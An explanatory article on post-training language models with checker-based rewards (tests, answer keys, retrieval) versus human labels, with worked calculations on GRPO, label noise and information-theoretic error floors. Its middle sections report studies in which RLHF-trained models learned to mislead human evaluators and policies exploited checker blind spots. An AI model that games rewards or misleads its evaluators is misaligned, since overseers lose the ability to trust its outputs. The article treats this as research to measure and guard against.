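# Training AI models on feedback from program execution, retrieval and tools

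## Human labels, ground truth and checkers

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it in post-training so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. Post-training requires a signal of which outputs are good. For several years that signal came mostly from people, who wrote example answers, graded outputs or chose between them. Developers now also produce rewards at scale by running the program that the model wrote or comparing its final answer with a stored one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists training on such rewards as the newest of three kinds of post-training, after fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences.

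Ground truth means whether an output really is correct or good by the intended standard, whoever judges it. The designer chooses that standard. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps counts as an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Human-only supervision is training in which the model learns about the ground truth only through human labels, rankings or demonstrations. A checker, which many papers call a verifier, is a procedure that scores an output by running, matching, proving or looking something up.

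### Training on human comparisons

The classic recipe has three steps, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes them in detail. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

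From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If it gives the scores a and b to answers A and B, its predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

When the two scores are equal, the predicted share of labelers who would choose A is 50%. A 1-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices.

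The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model being trained, answered a further 31,000 unlabeled prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the model, made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned starting model. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to produce answers that the reward model scores higher than a labeler would.

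In that third step, the policy learns about right and wrong answers only from scores that imitate the labelers' choices. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates don't measure accuracy, because two labelers who share a mistaken belief will agree. The researchers also conceded that the labelers could misread what the user wanted because they had not written most of the prompts.

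### What a label loses

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, describes human supervision as a channel in the sense of information theory: the truth enters at one end and a signal, possibly degraded, comes out at the other. The learner sees the task and the signal, never the truth itself. For a numerical rating the paper writes the signal S as

S = Y + ε + b(X) + (q(Y) − Y),

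where X is the task and Y the true quality of the output. The two Ys cancel, so the rating amounts to a coarsened version of the truth, q(Y), plus a shift b(X) and some noise ε. Rodriguez Dominguez offers the equation as an illustration, and the paper's theorems do not rely on it. It is still a convenient way to keep three losses apart.

Annotation noise (ε) is random error that averages out to zero, as when a tired labeler marks a correct program as wrong but would have marked it right the next morning. Preference distortion (b) is a consistent bias, such as favoring a longer program with tidy comments even though it crashes on an empty list. Semantic compression (q) gives the same label to cases that differ in truth, as when a labeler gives "four out of five" both to a program that fails on one rare date and to one that is correct but slow.

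Collecting more labels reduces only random error. If each labeler is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. But if the labelers all make the same mistakes because they share a preference for tidy comments, a vote of a hundred is no more accurate than a single labeler. Nor can anyone tell from "four out of five" ratings, however many there are, which of the two programs has the date bug. Rodriguez Dominguez derives from such losses of information, under certain assumptions, a minimum error that neither more data nor a larger model can remove unless some other signal carries information about the truth.

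### When a checker gives the reward

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used a checker as the training signal in *Tülu 3*. They kept the objective of human-feedback training, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a function that verifies answers. An answer earned 10 points if it passed the check and zero otherwise. The 29,946 prompts came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and from instructions with constraints that a short program can test, such as a length limit. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It raised the GSM8K score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%, which they attributed to its already being close to the benchmark's ceiling.

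Lambert and colleagues trained with PPO, which needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. The now common alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without that network and compares each output with its siblings. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the researchers sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a learned reward model. With a checker in that place the loop runs as follows. The policy writes several outputs for one prompt. The checker gives each a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the advantage of output i:

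Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is the reward of that output, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. The update then raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

If two of eight programs for a task pass the tests, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing program's reward is 0.75 above the mean and each failing program's is 0.25 below it, so the squared deviations sum to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failing one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

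*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation, so published values can differ slightly from these. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. A pass counts three times as much as a failure in all of these versions, but the weight of this group relative to groups from other prompts changes.

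A success earns a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one of the eight programs had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. To avoid such groups, many teams select problems before training. Lambert describes a common practice of sampling, for example, 16 answers per problem and keeping the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

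The calculation treats the 0s and 1s as correct. If one of the two passing programs is wrong but the tests missed the error, it still receives +1.73, the same as the correct program, and the update makes programs like it more likely. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

The idea of automatic checking is much older than the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI system can learn and keep up to date only what it can check without human help. The examples came largely from games, where the rules determine who has won. The chess machine Deep Blue checked its moves by search but relied on a position score that people had tuned, while the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) warned that checking a claim can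 take far more work than stating it. Verifying "there is a book on the table", for example, involves seeing the book and picking it up. Researchers had already trained language models on the results of running code and matching mathematical answers when Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR in November 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then made the method popular.

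### Kinds of checker, and who writes them

Checkers differ in what they do with an output, and also in where their content comes from.

| Checker | What happens to the output | Who usually supplies the content | What acceptance leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test execution | A computer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Programmers, and increasingly language models, write the tests | How the program behaves on other inputs |
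| Answer matching | A script extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key | Teachers, problem setters and annotators write the keys | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Proof checking | A proof assistant such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof | People design the logic; people or models write the formal statement | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
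| Retrieval | A search finds passages, and a comparison decides whether they support the claim | The authors of the documents | Whether the documents are true and up to date |
| Judge that uses tools | A language model runs searches or code and then gives a verdict | Developers write the instructions; the tools bring in their own content | Whether the judge read the evidence correctly |

CRITIC is an early method of the last kind. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model using CRITIC validates its outputs with search engines and other tools. This kind of judge is the hardest of the five to classify, because the evidence comes from outside the model but the verdict is still a model's opinion.

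Rodriguez Dominguez describes retrieval, program execution and tools as "auxiliary non-human signals". These checks run without a human, but their content often comes from people. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a competition problem, where anyone with the answer key can check a proposed answer at once, but only because someone did the work beforehand. It also notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay, for which nobody has prepared a key, can take longer than writing the essay.

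People's mistakes can therefore enter a checker too, where a single mistake can cause systematic errors. A labeler who misjudges a program spoils one label, but a wrong entry in an answer key makes the checker reject every correct answer to that problem, in every group, throughout training. The other two losses also occur with checkers. A programmer may write tests that require an output format the task never mentioned, and a pass or fail result conveys very little about a program. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that whether a checker tends to accept wrong outputs or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it, not on which family it belongs to.

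Running a test written by a person can still reveal information that no person had. The person decides what the program should return for a given input, but the run shows what it actually returns, which the person may not have foreseen. A labeler who only reads the code has to guess the output.

### A running example

Consider an invented coding model. Half of the programs it writes are right. Human labels, which come from people reading the code, are right 75% of the time, for right and wrong programs alike. A test suite rejects 2% of the right programs (false negatives) and accepts 10% of the wrong ones (false positives). Out of 1,000 programs this gives:

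| Signal | Accepted, of 500 right programs | Accepted, of 500 wrong programs | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| Test suite | 490 | 50 | 91% |

The Youden index, J, summarizes each row as the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate scores 0. The labels score 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and the suite scores 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88.

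The quality of the rewards depends on how often the model is right, although J does not. If the same model gets harder tasks, so that only 100 programs in 1,000 are right, and the suite's error rates stay the same, the suite accepts 98 right programs and 90 wrong ones. Almost half of the rewards then go to wrong programs.

The example also assumes that the suite's false positives occur at random, at a fixed rate of 10% of wrong programs. Training can change that rate. If the suite always passes some recognisable type of wrong program, each program of that type gets a positive advantage whenever others in its group fail, and the policy can learn to write more of them. Such a false positive is an exploitable error, and once the policy exploits it, the 10% measured before training no longer describes the programs the model writes.

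## Measure what the human labels get wrong

Before adding a checker, a designer needs to know how often the human labels are wrong and whether different labelers make the same mistakes. To find out, the designer takes outputs whose correctness is already known and has people label them with the same instructions, time limit, pay and tools as in production. If labelers get an hour for each test item but three minutes for each real one, the measured error rate will be too low.

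Known answers for checking human labels can come from good outputs in which researchers plant errors, from programming problems with thorough tests, or from experts who work without a time limit. These sources and answer keys also contain mistakes, so a second person should recheck a sample. It also helps to count the wrong outputs that labelers accept separately from the correct ones they reject, because only the first kind of error rewards the model for being wrong.

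### Random and shared error

In the running example, each human label is wrong 25% of the time. Suppose five people label every program and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever three, four or five of them err, which happens with probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104,

or about 10.4% of the time. The factors 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four labelers err. If the same 25% of programs mislead every labeler, however, the error stays at 25% for a panel of any size.

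The two can also occur together. Suppose all labelers mislabel the same 10% of programs, and each independently mislabels one in six of the rest. Each labeler is still wrong 25% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6), but no panel can get its error rate below 10%.

| Type of error | One label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Chance that a second labeler errs where the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
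| Independent | 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 25% |
| Mixed | 25% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 10.8% | 50% |
| Fully shared | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The three cases look identical when each program has only one label. Having different people label the same programs distinguishes them, as the last column shows. If errors are independent, a second labeler does no worse than usual on the programs the first got wrong. Asking the same person again a week later is less informative. A changed verdict points to carelessness or guessing, but a wrong verdict that stays the same could come from a personal habit or from a mistake everybody makes.

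Majority voting can make labels less accurate. If a program misleads 60% of labelers, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote of five labelers is wrong 68% of the time.

Where no known answers exist, experts can relabel a sample of the outputs. The sample should include programs on which the labelers agreed, because shared errors tend to produce unanimous verdicts. In the mixed case, five labelers agree on about 462 of 1,000 programs and are all wrong on about 100 of those. With independent errors, they agree on about 238 and are all wrong on about one. An expert who relabels 50 unanimous verdicts would find about 11 errors in the mixed case and probably none in the independent one. The expert needs more time or better evidence than the labelers had. Otherwise, the expert may make the same mistakes.

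### Errors that labelers miss

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated 100 pairs of long factual answers to prompts from the LongFact collection. They then introduced one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer of each pair, so they knew which answer was better. Three non-expert annotators chose the better answer or declared a tie. Ties made up 18% of the annotations, and the rest matched the known answer 76.83% of the time on average. Roughly 63% of all annotations therefore picked the right answer, and 19% picked the wrong one. The researchers used these labels as a benchmark for an AI annotator with web search.

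The result is close to the 75% in the running example, but the published averages don't show whether the three annotators missed the same planted errors. Ignoring ties, a majority of three would be wrong on about 14% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 23% if all three made the same errors. Some of the disagreement may also reflect style, since the annotators were choosing which of two answers they preferred.

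Confident wording can mislead many labelers in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. They asked the crowdworkers to mark factual errors and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They then carefully labeled 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

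| Style of the answers | Share that crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error | Share that the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. Hosking and colleagues had combined several labels per output by voting, but this didn't remove the bias. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of the trend in the researchers' column. The researchers also concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between the two columns is very wide for authoritative answers.

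A user study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), found a similar effect in step-by-step explanations. A confident tone multiplied the odds that participants detected a reasoning error by about 0.61, so someone who would otherwise catch half of the errors would catch about 38%. The participants' reported trust did not change, so asking labelers how much they trusted the answers would not have revealed the problem. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on other cues, namely length, formality and the number of citations.

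### Error rates after training

If the policy learns to produce cues that mislead labelers, training can raise the error rate of human labels, just as it can raise that of a test suite. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The known answers to the questions came from three to five readers per question, who had no time limit. For the programs, they came from an average of 34 tests per problem, which people had also written without a time limit.

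For question answering, the researchers trained two models, one with a reward model built from general chat preferences and the other with a reward model built from people's evaluations of similar arguments. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

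| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Those programs had fewer helper functions and were more tangled. Wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's typically failed the first.

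In one pair of wrong programs, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's original tests. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of them, yet it passed all of the evaluator's tests. This single pair does not show a general fall in the pass rate. In another pair, the trained model's program did better on the original tests, passing 26.8% against 0%.

Wen and colleagues also report that the programming evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If equally accurate labelers erred independently, the correlation between two of them would be the square of their correlation with the truth, here 0.49² = 0.24. The much higher figure of 0.63 suggests that the same programs misled many of the evaluators.

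### A disputed cause

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious faults in the original paper's training setup. For question answering, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

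Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the passages. Removing them did not bring back the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, so that pattern must also have depended on something else in the old setup.

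In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, the original researchers argue that truncation is common in popular training software. They add that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect in that task. The evaluators did make the errors in the table. It is uncertain how often a model trained on complete inputs would produce outputs that mislead people this much. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received a perfect rating, while unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading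 language became more common on one of its benchmarks. A designer should therefore repeat the measurement on the trained model's outputs.

### Helping people with hard programs

Some label errors occur because people can't understand an output in the time they have. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 11 expert and 19 non-expert programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. To help them, a language model split each program into smaller functions and described what each should do. The researchers checked that the split version gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the help didn't fix the bug.

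With help, the share of programs repaired well enough to pass every test rose from 56.7% to 90% for experts and from 30% to 63.3% for non-experts. Non-experts reached an average of 68% of test cases passed in 12 minutes instead of 40. The help made little difference on easy problems.

Repairing a program is a different task from labeling it right or wrong, so these gains don't translate directly into label accuracy. They are consistent with the finding that less readable programs misled evaluators more. The designer should not rely on intuition about which kind of help works, because when people guessed which of two ways of splitting a program would be more useful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

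### When more labels are enough

To find out whether more labels per output would be enough, the designer can collect nine independent labels on each of about 200 outputs whose correctness is known, then calculate the majority's error for panels of three, five and nine. More labels are enough if the error keeps falling and reaches the target at an affordable panel size. In the running example, a 5% target requires nine labels per program when errors are independent, but no number of labels reaches it in the mixed case. With 200 outputs, a measured error of 10% has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, so a result near the target requires a larger sample.

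If the error levels off above the target, the next step is to give the outputs that most labelers got wrong to people with more time, the source documents or a clearer version of the program. If these people judge them correctly and the cost is acceptable, the designer can improve the labeling conditions. Otherwise the labels need another source of evidence that detects mistakes the labelers' own checks miss. The students who judged programs could already run them, but their few simple tests missed errors that the benchmark's larger test suites caught.

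## Calculate what a second signal can add

When more labels no longer reduce the error, the designer can calculate how much a checker would add before paying for a large one. This requires only a sample of outputs with known correctness, plus the human label and the checker's verdict for each.

The calculation rests on Rodriguez Dominguez's argument that lost information leaves a minimum error, or error floor. The arithmetic for the second signal is sound and easy to use, but gaps in the argument for the floor limit what a designer can conclude from the arithmetic.

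### From the truth to the model

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a program is right with probability p, the uncertainty about it, called its entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. In the running example, half of the programs are right, so someone who knows nothing else about a program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A human label is right 75% of the time, so seeing the label leaves h(0.75) = 0.81 bits. The label therefore removes 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information between the truth Y and the label L, written I(Y; L).

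Rodriguez Dominguez treats training as a chain,

Y → L → Θ,

where Θ stands for the parameters of the trained model. Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, so whatever the model learns about the truth has to pass through the labels. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; L).

Processing a signal can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. In the example, labelers approve 500 of 1,000 programs, and 125 of them are wrong. No calculation that uses only the verdicts can identify the 125 wrong programs.

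The next step turns bits into errors. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits about the truth that a signal must carry if the average error is to be D or less. For a yes-or-no truth with even odds, where the error is the share of wrong verdicts,

R(D) = 1 − h(D).

An error of zero requires 1 bit per program, an error of 10% requires 0.53 bits, and an error of 25% requires 0.19 bits. Combining the steps gives

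R(D) ≤ I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; L) = 0.19,

so the error cannot fall below 25%. That minimum is the error floor. Here it agrees with common sense, because someone who sees one verdict on a program and nothing else can do no better than follow it.

### Adding the test suite

Let C be the verdict of the test suite. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in both signals into two parts:

I(Y; L, C) = I(Y; L) + I(Y; C | L).

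The last term, the conditional mutual information, is how much uncertainty about the truth the suite removes for someone who already knows the label. Rodriguez Dominguez calls the total the effective supervision capacity. The paper's version also includes a term for model-generated signals. The paper's condition for a useful checker is that I(Y; C | L) is greater than zero. If the checker removes all the uncertainty that the label leaves, the floor drops to zero.

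To calculate the term for the running example, suppose that the suite and the labelers err independently. The suite then accepts 98% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, whatever the labeler decided. For 2,000 programs this gives:

| Labeler | Test suite | Right programs | Wrong programs | Share right | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Accepts | 735 | 25 | 96.7% | 0.21 |
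| Approves | Rejects | 15 | 225 | 6.3% | 0.34 |
| Disapproves | Accepts | 245 | 75 | 76.6% | 0.79 |
| Disapproves | Rejects | 5 | 675 | 0.7% | 0.06 |

The average uncertainty left, weighted by group size, is 0.27 bits, so the two signals together carry 0.73 bits. The label alone carries 0.19 bits, and the same calculation gives 0.69 bits for the suite alone. The suite therefore adds 0.54 bits to the label, while the label adds only 0.04 bits to the suite. A pass-or-fail verdict can carry at most 1 bit, a limit that *Verification with Transfer* (2026) applies to every yes-or-no call to an outside source.

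These figures change with the difficulty of the tasks. If only 10% of the programs are right, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a program is right, because "wrong" is already a good guess. The label then provides 0.07 bits of information and the suite 0.26, although both are as accurate as before.

On real data, the designer counts how many outputs fall into each of the eight combinations of truth, label and verdict. The truth must be determined independently of the checker, since a test suite that defines the truth will look perfect. Small samples also slightly exaggerate the result. With 200 outputs, a useless checker will seem to add about 0.007 bits on average.

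More information does not always reduce errors, as the next table shows. The third column gives the floor from the rate-distortion formula, and the last column gives the lowest error achievable when judging each program from the listed signals.

| Signals | Information (bits) | Floor from the formula | Lowest error actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.19 | 25% | 25% |
| Test suite | 0.69 | 5.6% | 6% |
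| Both | 0.73 | 4.5% | 6% |

Adding the label to the suite lowers the floor from 5.6% to 4.5%, but the error stays at 6%. The label never changes the decision because the suite's verdict is the more likely answer in all four groups of programs. It does change how confident the designer can be, which helps in choosing programs for an expert to recheck.

Rodriguez Dominguez proves that a lower bound on the error falls when the checker adds information, but not that the error itself falls. Training can also fail to use the information. In one of the paper's experiments, mixing in a perfect test signal changed nothing because rescaling the scores cancelled its effect. For someone who has only the two verdicts, added information is necessary for fewer errors but not sufficient.

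### Checkers that repeat the label's mistakes

Suppose the designer trains a small model to imitate the labelers. It matches their verdict 90% of the time, and its mismatches are unrelated to the truth. The model is then right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and its verdicts on their own carry 0.12 bits of information about the truth. But they add nothing to the labels, because the labeler is still right 75% of the time when the two disagree.

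A second human reader with the same 75% accuracy and independent errors would add 0.14 bits. You therefore can't tell how much a checker adds from its accuracy alone.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that no series of checkers working from the same evidence can produce a more reliable decision than the best decision based on that evidence. If the odds that a program is right start even, a labeler's approval multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an independent pass from the suite multiplies them by 0.98/0.10 = 9.8. The result is 29.4 to 1, which matches the 735 right and 25 wrong programs in the first row of the table. If the suite and the program both behave the same way every time, a second run leaves the odds unchanged.

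The "best decision" in this result is the one a perfect reader would make, having overlooked nothing in the code. A panel of labelers cannot beat that reader, but it can beat a single labeler even though all of them read the same code.

Checkers can also share some of a labeler's mistakes without copying them all. Suppose the example stays the same except that the labelers also approve every wrong program the suite accepts, perhaps because the suite doesn't test leap years and the labelers don't consider them. The two signals together still carry 0.72 bits, almost as much as before. But they now both accept 100 wrong programs instead of 25, so 12% of the programs with double approval are wrong, up from 3.3%. The total barely changes because the suite's verdict has become more reliable on programs the labeler disapproved, where every program it accepts is now right. A designer who plans to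 reward programs with double approval should check the table's row for those programs as well as the total.

Such shared blind spots also limit what repeated training can achieve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a model keeps training against a fixed, imperfect checker. Training reduces the errors that the checker detects but not those it accepts, because nothing in the loop penalizes them. In the running example, half the programs are wrong and the suite accepts 10% of those, so 5% of the initial output is wrong but passes. That 5% would remain even if training removed every error the suite can detect. The analysis assumes that reducing detectable errors does not affect the undetected ones. The error rate could fall below 5% if the improvement carried over, or rise above 5% if the model learned to exploit the blind spot.

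### Whether lost information leaves a floor

The central theorem of Rodriguez Dominguez concerns a model that fits the human labels as well as possible. The paper defines γ as the smallest excess error, measured against the truth, among all the models that fit the labels best. It assumes γ is greater than zero and concludes that the trained model's excess error is at least γ, so the positive gap is an assumption. The proof does show that successful training on the labels ends at one of those best-fitting models, but it doesn't show that labels which lose information must produce a gap.

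Labels that each carry little information can still identify the best rule if their errors are random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that purely random label errors preserve the expected order of the candidate rules, so the rule that best fits enough noisy labels is close to the true one. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, each label carries only 0.19 bits. A rule that judges every program correctly will disagree with 25% of these labels, while a rule that misjudges 10% of the programs will disagree with 30% (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25). With enough programs, the correct rule will fit the labels best, provided that it is among the candidates.

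The random errors increase the number of labels needed. A standard bound on that number in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels. When 25% of labels are wrong, this factor is 4. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) shows that, with unlimited data, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the true ones, provided errors are equally likely on every item and occur less than 50% of the time.

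More data does not correct systematic errors. If 10% of programs have a leap-year bug and most labelers misjudge them, while the labels for the rest are right on average, the model that best fits the labels will be wrong on that 10% however much data there is. A useful checker has to supply information about those programs. The designer should therefore repeat the bit calculation on the outputs that most labelers misjudge, because a test suite can add 0.54 bits overall but very little on those outputs.

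The rate-distortion argument has the same problem because the chain Y → L → Θ leaves out the program, which a trained model reads when judging it. For a new program that wasn't used in training, the parameters alone contain no information about whether it is right, but the model may still judge it well by applying what it has learned to the code. The 25% floor applies to someone who has one label and cannot see the program.

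The paper also quantifies semantic compression. If two programs with true qualities of two and five both get a rating of four, a predictor that sees only the rating will be off by at least 1.5 on one of them. A model that reads the programs can tell them apart, but it can't learn which kind is better from ratings that never separate them, unless it can work this out from other cases. This is the most convincing part of the theory, and it shows that a second signal is most useful when it separates programs of different quality that get the same rating.

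The theorem on biased optimization is false as stated. According to the theorem, maximizing a human-aligned utility, defined as the true utility plus a bias, always loses some true utility unless the bias is the same for every policy. Suppose three policies have true utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the bias adds half of each, giving human-aligned utilities of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The bias varies, but the third policy is best on both scales, so no true utility is lost. The same happens whenever the bias is a positive multiple of the true utility. A loss occurs only if the bias changes which policy comes first, as when a preference for tidy comments ranks an incorrect program above a correct one.

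Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, offers a separate argument with more explicit assumptions. People first form a judgment about what they want and then express it, and each stage can transmit only a limited amount of information. Suppose the learner must identify one of M equally likely targets, and let K be the information in bits that the feedback can convey. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates missing information to the chance of a wrong guess, then gives

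error ≥ 1 − (K + 1) / log₂ M.

If a customer might want any of 1,024 house styles and the feedback conveys 4 bits, the learner picks the wrong style at least 50% of the time (1 − (4 + 1)/10). Labels about other customers do not help, because each target is new and the learner has only the feedback on that target. With just two possible targets, as with right and wrong programs, the formula gives zero or less, so it sets no minimum error rate.

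Cao also assumes that the context does not reveal the target. This is plausible when the target is a customer's taste, but false when it is the answer to a sum, because the question determines the answer.

### Running a program when the answer is already fixed

In Rodriguez Dominguez's setup, the truth is a function of the task, Y = f(X). If X contains the task and the program, and the task states clearly what the program should do, then X determines whether the program is right. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time could work this out by reading X, so it would have no uncertainty left before anyone ran a test, and every figure in the tables above would be zero. The 1 bit at the start of the running example is the uncertainty of someone who knows only that half of the programs are right.

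Factoring shows the problem on a small scale. The number 8,633 has exactly two prime factors, so a question asking for them already determines the answer. If a model proposes 83 and 103, multiplying them gives 8,549, which shows that the proposal is wrong. By the usual definition of information, this check adds none that wasn't already in the question. It still helps a model that can't multiply reliably, because it does the computation for the model. Running a program can help in the same way.

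*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for observers with limited computing power. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so ordinary information theory implies that the trained network contains almost no new information, even though its weights take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and strategy. But an observer who cannot repeat the thousands of hours of computation cannot get the network from the algorithm alone.

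Their definition starts from the shortest way to describe some data in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The program must run within a time limit T. If P* is the program that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(data)),

then the length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that time limit can learn. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to this observer.

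Unlike ordinary entropy, both quantities can grow through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues prove this for the second one using pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. The sequence's ordinary entropy cannot exceed the seed's, but its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length for an observer who cannot feasibly recover the seed. The proof requires that secure generators exist, which cryptographers assume but nobody has proved.

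One experiment showed how much the type of computation matters. Researchers took rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated every cell 48 times based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row fully determines the final one, so the ordinary uncertainty is zero in each case.

| Update rule | Progress of the model | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
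|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Learned the pattern quickly | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| Rule 54 | Kept improving with more computing power | Medium | High |

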